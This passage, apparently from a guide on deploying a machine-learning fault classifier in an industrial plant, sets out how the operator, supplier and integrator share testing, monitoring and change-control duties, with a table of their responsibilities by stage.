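The operator also takes several cheaper steps. The classifier's scores stay on a workstation inside the plant, and remote users see only the diagnosis. The supplier deletes its copy of the training data when the contract allows. Nobody may use a "normal" diagnosis as a reason to ignore another alarm or skip an inspection.

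These tasks need clear owners. Gupta and Dasgupta assign protection of the communication channel to network staff and work on the model itself to data scientists, and CISA wants the parties to define their responsibilities explicitly. For this plant, the division could look like this:

| Stage | Operator | Supplier | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Lists dangerous faults and the delay each can tolerate | Discloses the design, any public model in the product and its use of plant data | Maps the path of every signal |
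| Installation | Approves alarm thresholds and keeps the protection system separate | Provides a frozen copy for testing and a way to disable the model | Sets up network zones, access rights and logs |
| Acceptance test | Sets a pass mark for each fault | Tests the complete copy with several surrogates | Tests data delays, lost connections and the return to manual control |
| Normal operation | Checks readings independently and practises the fallback | Reports new weaknesses and repeats the test after retraining | Reports changes to sensors, preprocessing or the network |
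| After an alarm | Keeps the process safe and decides whether to use the fallback | Runs the stored inputs through the logged model version | Finds out where the readings changed |

The operator should ask an independent tester to repeat part of the supplier's test, since the supplier has an interest in a good result. The tester needs the full design and the frozen copy, under a contract that protects both.

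Changes that fall between two companies' responsibilities need particular attention. Suppose the integrator adds a smoothing filter six months after installation to reduce false alarms. The filter changes the model's inputs, so the earlier test no longer covers the system in use. But the supplier may see no reason to retest a model it hasn't changed, and the integrator may regard the filter as routine maintenance. The contract should require the integrator to report the change, the supplier to repeat the test, and the operator to use the classifier only for advice until the new results arrive.
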